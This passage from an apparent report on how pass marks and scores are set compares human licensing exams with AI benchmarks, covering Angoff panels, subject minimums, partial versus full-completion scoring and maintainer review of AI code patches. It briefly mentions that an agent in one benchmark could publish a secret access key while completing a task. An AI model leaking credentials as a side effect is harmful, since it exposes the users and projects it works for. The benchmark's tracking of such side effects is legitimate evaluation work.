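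These procedures make judges more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which judges discussed the items without seeing candidates' results. Their estimates moved closer together but no closer to how candidates performed. Judges may also have different borderline candidates in mind. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that the whole mark depends on how someone describes this imaginary person, often in a single phrase. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, reject the exercise on principle and instead ask judges how important it is to know the answer to each item, however hard candidates find it. An easy question about a fatal drug interaction would then count for more than a difficult one about a rare and harmless rash.

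Other methods set the pass mark using the scores of people whose competence is already known. In the borderline-group method, supervisors name clerks whose work is only just acceptable, the clerks take the test, and their median score becomes the pass mark. In the contrasting-groups method, supervisors sort clerks into competent and not yet competent, and the insurer compares the two groups' scores to set the pass mark.

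| Pass mark | Competent clerks who fail | Not yet competent clerks who pass | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 75% | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| 80% | 35 | 6 | 41 |

Of these three marks, 75% produces the fewest errors. If a false pass costs the insurer three times as much as a false fail, the weighted totals are 85, 60 and 53, and 80% becomes the best choice. This method ties the mark to performance on the job, which judges using the Angoff method can only imagine. But it needs people who have done the job without passing the test, and they are scarce in licensed professions.

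### Minimums in each subject

The Korean rule requires an average of at least 60% and at least 40% in every subject. The average is compensatory, so a high mark in one subject can offset a low mark in another, but high marks elsewhere can't make up for a mark below 40%.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, applied such rules to AI models. Their benchmark KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 questions from the examinations for 14 Korean professional licences, and most of the licences use the 40% and 60% rules. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1%, and passed 10 of the 14 examinations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode scored 77.7% but passed 12. Grok-3-beta and Llama-4-Maverick scored within 0.3 points of each other, but Grok passed seven examinations and Llama four.

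On the pharmacist's examination, three models scored above 85% overall but failed because they missed the minimum in pharmaceutical law. The minimum exists because a pharmacist with the same marks might be excellent on how drugs work but unsafe on what she may dispense. The examination for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, has the 40% minimums but no required average. Hong and colleagues report that no model passed it.

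India's chartered accountancy examinations require 40% in each paper and 50% across a group of papers. Gupta, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy*, tested six models from 2024. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 56% over all the papers. It scored 93% in auditing and ethics but 20% in taxation.

Chance can easily change whether a candidate meets a subject minimum, because each minimum applies to a short part of the test. If a subject has 20 questions, a candidate who can answer half of all such questions would miss the 40% minimum about 13% of the time. A candidate who can answer only 30% of them would clear it about 23% of the time. An examiner who wants to enforce a minimum therefore needs enough questions in that subject as well as in the whole paper.

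The sensible rule depends on whether strength in one part of the job can make up for weakness in another. If most of the insurer's claims are for cars and a few are for injuries, a compensatory mark lets a clerk pass on car claims alone. That does no harm if a colleague handles the injury claims, but a clerk who handles both needs a minimum score in each.

### Whether a pass predicts good practice

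Patients benefit from a licensing examination only if its scores are related to how doctors later practise. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues investigated this in a 2007 study of 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and later practised in Ontario or Quebec. In part of this examination, observers grade how well candidates communicate with people playing patients. By 2005, 17% of the doctors had received at least one complaint that the medical authorities retained after investigation. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 38% more retained complaints (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). Two standard deviations is about the gap between a candidate near the top sixth of the class and one near the bottom sixth. Most low scorers would still have had no such complaint.

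John Norcini and colleagues found a similar pattern for deaths in hospital. Their 2014 study covered about 61,000 Pennsylvania admissions for heart attack or heart failure, treated by about 2,500 doctors trained outside the United States. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, a score one standard deviation higher on the clinical knowledge licensing examination was associated with about a 4% lower risk of death. With a baseline of 50 deaths per 1,000 patients, that is a difference of about two deaths.

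Not every score predicts later practice. *Do clinical and communication skills scores on credentialing exams predict potentially inappropriate antibiotic prescribing?* followed foreign-trained doctors who had taken an American examination before their hospital training. Those with better interpersonal scores prescribed fewer antibiotics for colds and sinus infections, even 8 to 15 years into practice. Scores for taking a history, examining patients and reaching a diagnosis showed no significant link with prescribing. One explanation is that hospital training improves these skills, so earlier scores no longer reflect a doctor's ability.

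All this evidence leaves out candidates who failed and never got a licence. These candidates have no patients, so researchers can't count complaints or deaths. They know only that, among doctors who entered practice, higher scores go with somewhat better results, and they have to guess from this how the failed candidates would have done. Testing the pass mark directly would mean letting a random group of failed candidates practise, which no regulator could defend.

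Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, reviewed the literature for Britain's medical regulator, which was planning its own examination. Of 73 papers on national licensing examinations, only 24 contained evidence about validity, and the rest were opinion or description. They found correlations with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but no evidence that introducing an examination had made doctors better. A government deciding whether to introduce one needs that causal evidence. Certification requires only that scores identify good doctors, whether or not the examination improved them. The Canadian and Pennsylvanian results support this weaker claim, though the effects are too small to conclude much about any one doctor from a score.

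In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) studied 9,340 American doctors whose supervisors had rated them during their last year of training. Doctors rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive patient complaints in their first year of independent practice. The supervisors had seen their trainees with more real patients than any examination could include.

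### Tests in which the candidate does the work

Simulated-patient examinations are designed to resemble the job more closely. The candidate goes from room to room and meets an actor with a different complaint in each, while a trained observer fills in a checklist. A doctor who has memorised the causes of chest pain still has to ask the right questions and notice the answers. In Kane's terms, this format makes extrapolation to real work easier, but generalisation is harder because each case takes so long that the candidate can meet only a few.

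Examiners measure the effect with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between candidates. It is 1 if another set of cases would give the same relative scores and 0 if the scores are pure noise. *Do physician communication skills influence screening mammography utilization?* gives figures for the Canadian examination. Candidates take histories and examine patients in 16 or 17 cases of five to ten minutes each, and the reliability of their scores for these skills ranged from 0.59 to 0.75 across sittings. Only three or four cases count towards the communication score, and its reliability ranged from 0.25 to 0.50. The two scores measure different skills, so the number of cases may not explain the whole difference.

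The communication score can have low reliability and still predict complaints, as Tamblyn found. Across thousands of doctors, the luck of the cases largely averages out, so a modest relationship can be detected. That luck remains in a single candidate's score, so someone near the pass mark may pass or fail because of which patients they saw.

*Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* analysed the checklist scores of 39 foreign-trained doctors who wanted to practise in Canada. Consistent differences between the doctors accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in scores. Another 45% came from different doctors doing well on different cases. For example, one did well with the headache and badly with the chest pain, and another did the reverse. Differences in case difficulty accounted for 4.6%, and differences in how raters marked particular cases accounted for the remaining 45%.

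If every candidate sees the same $n$ cases and raters, the reliability of their order is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pc}^2/n},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between candidates and $\sigma_{pc}^2$ the variance from the interaction. Easy cases and harsh raters drop out because they affect everyone equally. They do matter to a fixed pass mark, since a harsh set of raters can push the whole group below it. For that decision, all three sources of noise belong in the denominator:

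$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + (\sigma_{pc}^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2)/n},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ comes from the difficulty of the cases and $\sigma_r^2$ from the raters. The study's variance shares give these results:

| Cases | Reliability for ranking candidates | Reliability for comparing a candidate with a fixed mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 34 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

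The study reports a coefficient of 0.62, about what the first formula gives for 14 cases. The variance shares are rough because the study included only 39 doctors. The last column also holds only if another sitting would bring new cases and new raters and nobody would adjust the pass mark. An Angoff panel that judged the particular cases could allow for their difficulty, and training could reduce the differences between raters. Even so, the columns show that the same examination ranks candidates tolerably well but places them poorly against an absolute standard.

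Longer cases are a poor substitute for more cases. If an examiner has 160 minutes per candidate, sixteen ten-minute cases would give a ranking reliability of 0.66. Four 40-minute cases could match this only if each had a quarter of the noise of a ten-minute case. A longer conversation gives the rater more evidence, but it can't show how a doctor who is good with headaches would handle chest pain. High consistency within a case can also mislead. In this study, checklist items within a case often agreed closely, with coefficients from 0.54 to 0.94, but this mainly shows that the raters had formed a consistent view of one conversation.

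The 39 doctors then took a harder test. Twenty-five passed the first stage, an examination, and 24 of them went on to supervised practice with real patients. Sixteen passed that stage and received restricted licences. The other eight, one-third of those supervised, failed despite having passed the examination. Nobody knows how the 14 who failed the examination would have done in supervised practice.

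The same arithmetic applies to a full-performance test of an AI system. The more the system's performance varies from claim to claim, the more whole claims the insurer has to include.

### When an AI system clears a human pass mark

Claims that AI systems have passed professional examinations became common after March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar examination with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez challenged this figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), noting that it appeared to come from a comparison with February candidates, many of whom had failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile among July candidates, at the 62nd among first-time candidates, and at the 48th among those who passed. Compared with those who passed, its essays were at about the 15th percentile. He also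 questioned how the essays had been marked.

The dispute was mostly about GPT-4's percentile rank, which can fall by 40 points when the comparison group changes. Its reported score of 298 out of 400 was above the pass mark in every state that used this examination, regardless of the comparison group. But if the essays were marked too generously, the score was too high, so whether GPT-4 passed depends on the marking.

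Newer models pass a wide range of exams. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, tested 60 models on 30 sample exams from an international board that certifies software testers, with a pass mark of 65%. A version of GPT-5 from August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30. Some margins were thin. On the exam for testing computer games, GPT-5 averaged 66.2% over three runs, about half a mark above the 26 out of 40 it needed. A nearly identical version of GPT-5 passed 29 exams and failed the other by less than one percentage point, a shortfall well within sampling error.

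Results in cybersecurity were more mixed. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) used 80% as the standard of a certified professional because certificates such as Cisco's typically have a pass mark of about 80%. The best models reached it on Cisco's networking questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 81%, reached it on questions about a formal standard for the security of industrial control systems. The top score on questions about the security company Fortinet's products was 62.4%.

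The Angoff example shows why these passes and fails are hard to interpret. A pass mark is set for particular questions, but Keppler and colleagues collected their questions from websites where exam candidates share them. They acknowledge that people tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising. If the collection is harder than the official exam, a certified engineer might also score below 80% on it. Without scores from people on the same questions, the 80% pass mark can't represent human competence very precisely.

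The benchmarks also leave out parts of the examinations, so a model that reaches the pass mark has passed only part of an examination. KMMLU-Pro contains only multiple-choice questions and omits essays, questions with images and the later stages that some candidates must pass. It uses a pass mark of about 54% for the lawyers' examination, although Korea passes only a set proportion of candidates, those with the highest scores. Ul Haq and Cabot omitted the essays from the expert-level certificates, and *CyberCertBench* under-represents practical configuration tasks.

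Even a complete examination would leave a deeper objection. An examination samples knowledge, but a licence allows someone to do a job that also requires skills the examination never tested. Let $K$ mean that a candidate has the knowledge and $U$ that the candidate has the untested skills. Then

$$P(K \text{ and } U \mid \text{pass}) = P(K \mid \text{pass}) \times P(U \mid K, \text{pass}).$$

For a new doctor, the second factor is fairly high because she learned pharmacology during years in which she also examined patients, worked in a team and found out when to call for help. Many licensing systems also require a degree or supervised practice, so they don't rely on the examination alone. A language model can acquire the knowledge from text without any of that experience. Its score may give the same evidence about $K$ as a doctor's would, but the second factor is unknown. The eight foreign-trained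 doctors who failed supervised practice show that this factor isn't close to 1 even for people.

A pass mark of 60% can be tolerable for the same reason. Examiners expect a pharmacist to recognise many of the questions she can't answer and look them up, rather than get 40% of prescriptions wrong. Judges who set an Angoff mark picture a person with these habits, so their estimates don't apply to a system that answers every question with equal confidence.

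Defenders of such examinations for AI can reply that the first factor is still worth knowing. An exam on drug interactions tests knowledge of them whether a person or an AI takes it. Hong and colleagues treat meeting professional standards as necessary before a legal assistant is deployed, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient. Some uses also depend mainly on knowledge. If a licensed pharmacist consults the system and makes the decision herself, she supplies most of the skills the exam doesn't test.

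Ul Haq and Cabot provide some support for this reply. Because the sample examinations are public and a model could have memorised them, they altered questions that the two successful models had answered correctly, for instance by substituting synonyms, reordering the options or adding irrelevant sentences. GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the 515 altered versions correctly and Gemini 91.5%. Since only correctly answered questions were selected, any randomness in the answers could only lower the score. The results suggest that most of the original performance didn't depend on exact wording. GPT-5 failed most often when the correct choice was "none of the above", which accounted for 12 of its 33 errors. The same situation arises in insurance work when none of the standard settlements fits a claim.

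The models also made mistakes more often on questions that the board classes as more demanding. Gemini correctly answered 98% of questions that required recalling a term and about 81% of those that required analysing a situation. An examiner would expect roughly the same pattern from a person, which makes the total score easier to interpret, but the pattern doesn't show how the models would do on skills that the exam doesn't test.

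On balance, a pass is evidence of the sampled knowledge, as the defenders argue, but the objectors are right that it isn't enough for a licence. A fail also needs careful interpretation, because the Korean law papers and the Fortinet questions test what a model knows unaided, and a product that can search the statutes or the manufacturer's manual may do much better.

The insurer could find a pass mark suited to AI systems by repeating the contrasting-groups study with several systems known to have good records on live claims and several known to have bad ones. Most buyers have neither group, so when they use the human pass mark, they rely on an assumption about untested skills that nobody has checked for machines.

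## Partial credit and full completion compared on the same runs

Korea's pharmacist exam sets a minimum score for each subject, so a candidate's knowledge of drugs can't make up for failing pharmaceutical law. Partial credit can hide a similar weakness within a single task. The system that met 17 of the insurer's 20 requirements on every claim scored 85% but settled none of them. Many tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long assignments by operating software, now award partial credit. Several also report how many tasks the agents fully completed in the same runs, which shows how far apart the two scores can be.

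### From checks to finished tasks

Suppose a task has 27 checks and a system meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial-credit score averages 95%. It finishes the task only if it meets all 27 checks, and the probability of that is

$$0.95^{27} \approx 0.25.$$

Under the same assumption, a modest improvement on each check makes a large difference to the number of finished tasks:

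| Checks met (also the average partial credit) | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 99% | 76% |

If the checks aren't independent, the partial score tells a tester much less about full completion. Let $\mu$ be the average partial score, $F$ the share of attempts that meet every check, and $n$ the number of equally weighted checks. A finished attempt adds 1 to the average and an unfinished one adds at least 0, so $\mu \ge F$. An unfinished attempt also misses at least one check, so it adds at most $1-1/n$. That gives

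$$\mu \le F + (1-F)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Rearranging this and combining it with the other bound gives

$$\max\{0,\; 1-n(1-\mu)\} \;\le\; F \;\le\; \mu.$$

If a system passes an average of 95% of 27 checks per run, its full completion rate could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. A system with 95% completion passes no checks in the remaining runs, while one with 0% completion could miss one or two checks in every run. Both could pass each individual check 95% of the time, so even reporting the pass rate for every check would not distinguish them.

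The average must exceed 96.3% to guarantee that the system finishes any tasks, and must reach 99.3% to guarantee that it finishes 80% of them. When checks carry different weights, the smallest weight, as a share of the total, replaces $1/n$. A test with one check worth 1% of the credit could therefore give 99% to a system that never finishes a task.

### Weights, mandatory checks and prerequisites

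Most partial-credit scores are weighted averages. Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, a test of agents that work by typing commands, use the usual formula:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on check $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. An average lets easy successes make up for a serious error, so some testers make certain checks mandatory. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, sets the whole score to zero if an agent fails a mandatory requirement, such as getting approval before it moves money.

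Suppose the insurer checks each claim for five things: the right policy (10% of the credit), the right deduction (20%), the right amount (30%), the right payee (30%) and a letter to the customer (10%). One system pays the wrong person but does everything else correctly. Another omits the letter.

| Scoring rule | Wrong payee | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | 80% |
| The weights above | 70% | 90% |
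| The weights above, with the payee mandatory | 0% | 90% |
| Full completion | 0% | 0% |

Prerequisites address a different problem, credit for a step that came out right by accident. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) counts a check as failed if any check it depends on has failed, then calculates the share of checks that still pass. If the insurer made the deduction a prerequisite for the amount, a system that misread the deduction but still arrived at the right amount would lose credit for both.

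Strict rules of this kind can throw away real progress. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, set agents 120 tasks in PowerPoint and considered an existing rule under which a zero on any critical criterion makes the whole score zero. They rejected it because it gave nothing to an agent that had added the required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place. Their own rule averages the critical criteria and subtracts a penalty for failures on the rest:

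$$S = \max\{0,\; \bar s_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1-\bar s_{\text{non}})\}.$$

An agent that meets every critical criterion and no others scores 70%. One that meets half the critical criteria and all the others scores 50%, even if the slide is useless without the half it missed.

Each of these rules reflects a judgment about how bad a particular mistake is, much as an Angoff pass mark reflects judgments about borderline candidates. A partial score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that produced it.

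### The same runs under both rules

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, consists of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using evidence scattered across emails, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit.

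If Opus 4.8 had met 27 independent checks at that rate, it would have finished about one task in eleven million. Real checks tend to succeed or fail together, partly because some tasks are much easier than others and because one mistake can spoil several checks. Assuming independence is therefore a poor way to estimate full completion from partial credit, and testers who want to know how many tasks a system finishes have to count them.

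The two scores also ranked some systems differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The gap in finished tasks is about one standard error if we treat the results as separate samples, so another set of 108 tasks could reverse it.

Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern on 362 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest partial credit of seven models but came fourth on full completion. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the most tasks but came fifth on partial credit. In *PPT-EVAL*, an agent that edited the files through code earned slightly more partial credit on easy tasks than the human participants (0.93 against 0.92), but it finished only 80% of those tasks, while the participants finished 88%.

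A simple calculation helps explain these reversals. If $\mu$ is the average partial score and $F$ the share of tasks finished, the average credit for unfinished work is

$$\frac{\mu-F}{1-F}.$$

| Test | System | Finished | Partial credit | Average credit for unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
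| | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Lai and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 78.7% | 61% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 82.4% | 70% |
| Kerboua and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 75.0% | 34% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 73.5% | 30% |
| Rupawalla, single-turn tasks | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 51.3% | 21% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 43.8% | 3% |

The last column ranges from 3% to 70%, and much of that range probably comes from the scoring rules. Rupawalla's mandatory checks turn many unfinished attempts into zeros, so his partial scores stay fairly close to full completion. Partial scores can't be compared across these tests.

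Bank-World also shows how a lead in partial credit can come from a small number of attempts. Four models each tried its 50 banking tasks eight times. Half of the tasks involve a conversation with a simulated employee. On the single-turn tasks, Gemini had 77 full passes and Opus had 84, but 28 of Gemini's unfinished attempts earned partial credit, compared with only four of Opus's. Gemini therefore had a higher average score despite its lower completion rate.

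On the tasks with a conversation, the leader by average score changed with the grader. When GPT-6.1 Sol graded the attempts, Opus led Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510. When Opus graded the same attempts, Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566. The two graders disagreed on only 3.6% of the individual judgments, but that was enough to reverse the order. Opus had the most full passes under both graders. None of the differences between models on these tasks was statistically conclusive, so the safest reading is that the test didn't separate them. Rupawalla works for the company that built the benchmark, and the company keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

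In all these studies, the reversals occur among systems with similar scores. Systems that are far apart usually rank in the same order under either rule. The three weakest in *OSWORLD 2.0*, for example, earned about 22% partial credit and finished fewer than 5% of the tasks. A buyer can therefore use either score to make a shortlist, but the two scores differ widely as measures of how often a system finishes the job.

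### Moving the pass mark

Some tests fall between partial credit and full completion because they set a pass mark for each task. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Each request has about four components, and an AI judge scores each component from 1 to 5. An agent passes a task if its weighted average is at least 85% of the maximum and no component scores below 3.

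Huang and colleagues then rescored the same 1,463 runs with other marks. The runs came from 19 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory).

| Configuration | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 86% | 75% | 55% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 62% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 5% |
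| GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code | 52% | 44% | 32% | 21% | 10% |
| All 19 configurations | 54% | 44% | 32% | 18% | 7% |

The best configuration can thus pass 86% of the tasks or 12% of them, depending on the pass mark the testers chose. The pass rate changes sharply with the pass mark because the scoring scale is coarse. On a task with four equally weighted components, four scores of 4 out of 5 make 80% and fail, but raising one of them to 5 makes 85% and passes. A one-point disagreement about one component can therefore decide the result, and two people who scored the same components agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

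The ranking changed much less. The rank correlation with the results at 85% was 0.97 at a mark of 75% and 0.94 at 90%, and it fell to 0.87 at 95%, where few runs passed. In Koyejo's terms, the test works as a compass under almost any of these marks, but each mark would issue a different certificate. (Koyejo is also one of the authors of this paper.)

GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate. It passed more tasks at every pass mark than several other configurations with higher averages, so its failed runs must have scored very low. Invalid output files are a plausible cause, since a file in the wrong format scores zero on every component. A zero lowers the average much more than a near miss does, but each counts as one failure in the pass rate. A user who can spot a broken file immediately and run the agent again may prefer this configuration to one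 that produces mediocre work every time.

Requiring a minimum of 3 on each component had little effect. Without it, only five more of the 1,463 runs would have passed at 85%, because with four equally weighted components, a run with a 2 can reach 85% only if the other three are all 5s. Raising the minimum to 4 cut the pass rate from 31.7% to 28.8%.

### What partial credit can show

The main argument for partial credit is that full-completion scoring gives every failed run the same score. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes three failed runs of the same sales-analysis task. One met three of nine requirements and another met five. The record of the third run showed all nine met, but the official test rejected its saved file. With the official result counted as a tenth item, the runs scored 30%, 50% and 90%. A developer would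 want to fix different things in each.

In the *WebArena-Pro* results, 375 of the 633 failed runs by the coding agents earned some credit. One agent collected the details of an order from two other applications and filled in the sales form, but ran out of steps before saving it. A higher step limit might have let it finish, but would not help an agent that looked for the wrong customer from the start.

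Partial credit can also reveal changes that a pass/fail result misses. Qin and colleagues compared pairs of agent runs, one with access to a "skill" (a package of written instructions for a kind of work) and one without. In 879 pairs, both runs had the same pass/fail result. The partial score was more than 10 points higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 10 points lower in 18.7%. Some of this variation would occur even between runs under identical conditions, but a developer can examine the runs that got worse to find out whether the instructions caused the drop.

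Partial credit gets more information out of a small number of tasks, too. Suppose a system meets each of $n$ independent checks at rate $p$, and a tester wants to detect a slight change in $p$. The number of tasks needed under full completion, divided by the number needed under partial credit, is

$$\frac{1-p^n}{n\,p^{n-1}(1-p)}.$$

For 27 checks, the ratio is about 2 when $p$ is 95% and about 61 when it is 80%. At 80% the system hardly ever finishes a task, so the completion rate stays near zero even as the system improves. Testers of dangerous abilities value partial credit partly because it can give an earlier warning in such cases. The advantage shrinks as the checks become more dependent, and it disappears if they all succeed or fail together. The extra precision applies to $p$, the success rate on individual checks, and a tester can turn it into a precise estimate of full completion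 only by assuming how the checks are related.

A dispute over whether AI abilities appear suddenly involved the same arithmetic. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that small models almost always failed some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, and that success rose sharply once models passed a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. An answer with $n$ digits counts as correct only if every digit is right, so if each digit is right with probability $p$, the success rate is roughly $p^n$, which stays near zero until $p$ is high.

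Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by how much of each answer would have to change to be correct, and the improvement with model size became gradual. They found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under only two scoring rules, which gave no credit for close answers. They also made jumps appear in image models by choosing an all-or-nothing scoring rule.

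Wei answered in a blog post that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone adding 15 and 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues added an empirical objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). When they compared models by how well each predicted text during training, performance on several tests stayed at chance until that measure crossed a threshold, even under continuous scoring. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all.

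Schaeffer's point is important for forecasting, because a smooth score can reveal an ability before the completion rate does. Wei's point matters more for certification, because when a job needs the whole answer, usefulness rises sharply even if the underlying skill has improved steadily.

### When unfinished work has no value

An average partial score measures usefulness only if the value of the work rises in proportion to the checks met, which is sometimes roughly true. Suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes to settle a claim from scratch, or six minutes to check a draft plus the time to redo whatever is wrong. A draft with 17 of 20 requirements right would save her about 20 minutes, and one with eight right would save about six. If the insurer has clerks to finish the work, partial credit is a reasonable guide to what the system is worth.

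If the system works alone, the insurer gets none of that saving, and an unfinished claim may leave it worse off than no attempt. One type of task in Lai and colleagues' benchmark asks an agent to find an outdated entry on a task list, remove it and create the correct one. No model completed more than 17.4% of these tasks. Many agents identified the outdated entry and attempted a replacement, but didn't complete both steps. An agent that adds the new entry without removing the old one leaves colleagues with two contradictory instructions instead of one outdated one.

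In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent has to divide $40,000 among three partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the payments added up to exactly $40,000, but one partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little. A check on the total alone would have accepted all 15. Agents also failed to complete the required actions in 173 of the 574 single-turn attempts in which their main decision was acceptable.

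Weights and mandatory checks can prevent many small successes from masking a serious error, but only if the tester anticipated the error. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent could upload a project to a code-sharing site and also publish a secret access key in one of the project's files. The testers look for such side effects on a subset of tasks and report them separately from the score, so a reader who sees only the score would not know about the key.

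Partial credit is also harder to measure accurately. Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare solutions at known levels of progress for 30 PowerPoint tasks. Their automatic scoring correctly classified all the solutions with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. The researchers later fixed faults the exercise exposed.

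Qin and colleagues tested how well a partial score based only on the record of a run predicts the official result. The AUC was 0.689, meaning that a randomly chosen passing run would outscore a randomly chosen failing run about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. They recommend reporting both the score and whether the run broke any requirement, because a run can score high and still fail because of a single violation.

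Full completion also has weaknesses. It counts a missing letter as just as bad as a payment to the wrong person, and one faulty check can fail a system that did the job correctly. With 27 checks that each wrongly reject good work 1% of the time, independently, about 24% of perfect attempts would fail. Under partial credit, the same errors would lower the average score of those attempts by only one percentage point. All-or-nothing scoring therefore needs very accurate checks, and each should test a real requirement of the job.

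If a system will work alone, the evidence favours basing certification on full completion and publishing partial credit beside it to show how the failures happened. When a person will finish the system's drafts, the time that person saves is a better measure than either score, and partial credit is only a rough substitute for it.

### How often the system has to succeed

Even when only full completion counts, someone has to decide what share of tasks a system must finish. Work by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, shows the effect of this choice. METR times people on a range of tasks, records whether a model completes each one, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will complete half the tasks, which is different from earning half credit on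 each.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% success. The Decoder reported both figures but put only the longer one in its headline, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's estimate at 50% was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

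The two published figures are enough to reconstruct the approximate curve. If $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}.$$

Setting $h$ to 289 minutes and $P(27)$ to 0.8 gives $b \approx 0.58$. The curve then predicts about 71% success on tasks that take a person an hour and 43% on tasks that take eight hours. For 90% success, the horizon falls to about seven minutes. The curve doesn't show whether the model is erratic on every task or always succeeds on some and always fails on others, a difference that pass^k reveals.

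The success rate that a job requires depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a finished task saves the insurer an amount $V$ and a failed one costs it $C$. Letting the system work alone pays, on average, if

$$pV > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{V+C}.$$

A system breaks even at a 50% success rate if a failure costs as much as a success saves, and at 80% if a failure costs four times as much. A system with Opus 4.5's success rates would be worth using for hour-long tasks in the first case but would lose money on them in the second.

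## Passing work checked against the standard of the job

The break-even calculation assumes that a task marked as finished is finished. On most AI tests a program does the marking, and nobody who would have to use the work sees it. Several research teams have tried to measure how often such programs pass unusable work by asking people who know the job to judge AI work as they would judge anyone else's.

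### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the grader runs tests to see whether it works. In the real projects, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official version.

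In March 2026 METR published a comparison of the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects, to review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The maintainers were not told who had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

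Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged to fix the same problems. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate that could be expected for good work and divided each AI model's rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

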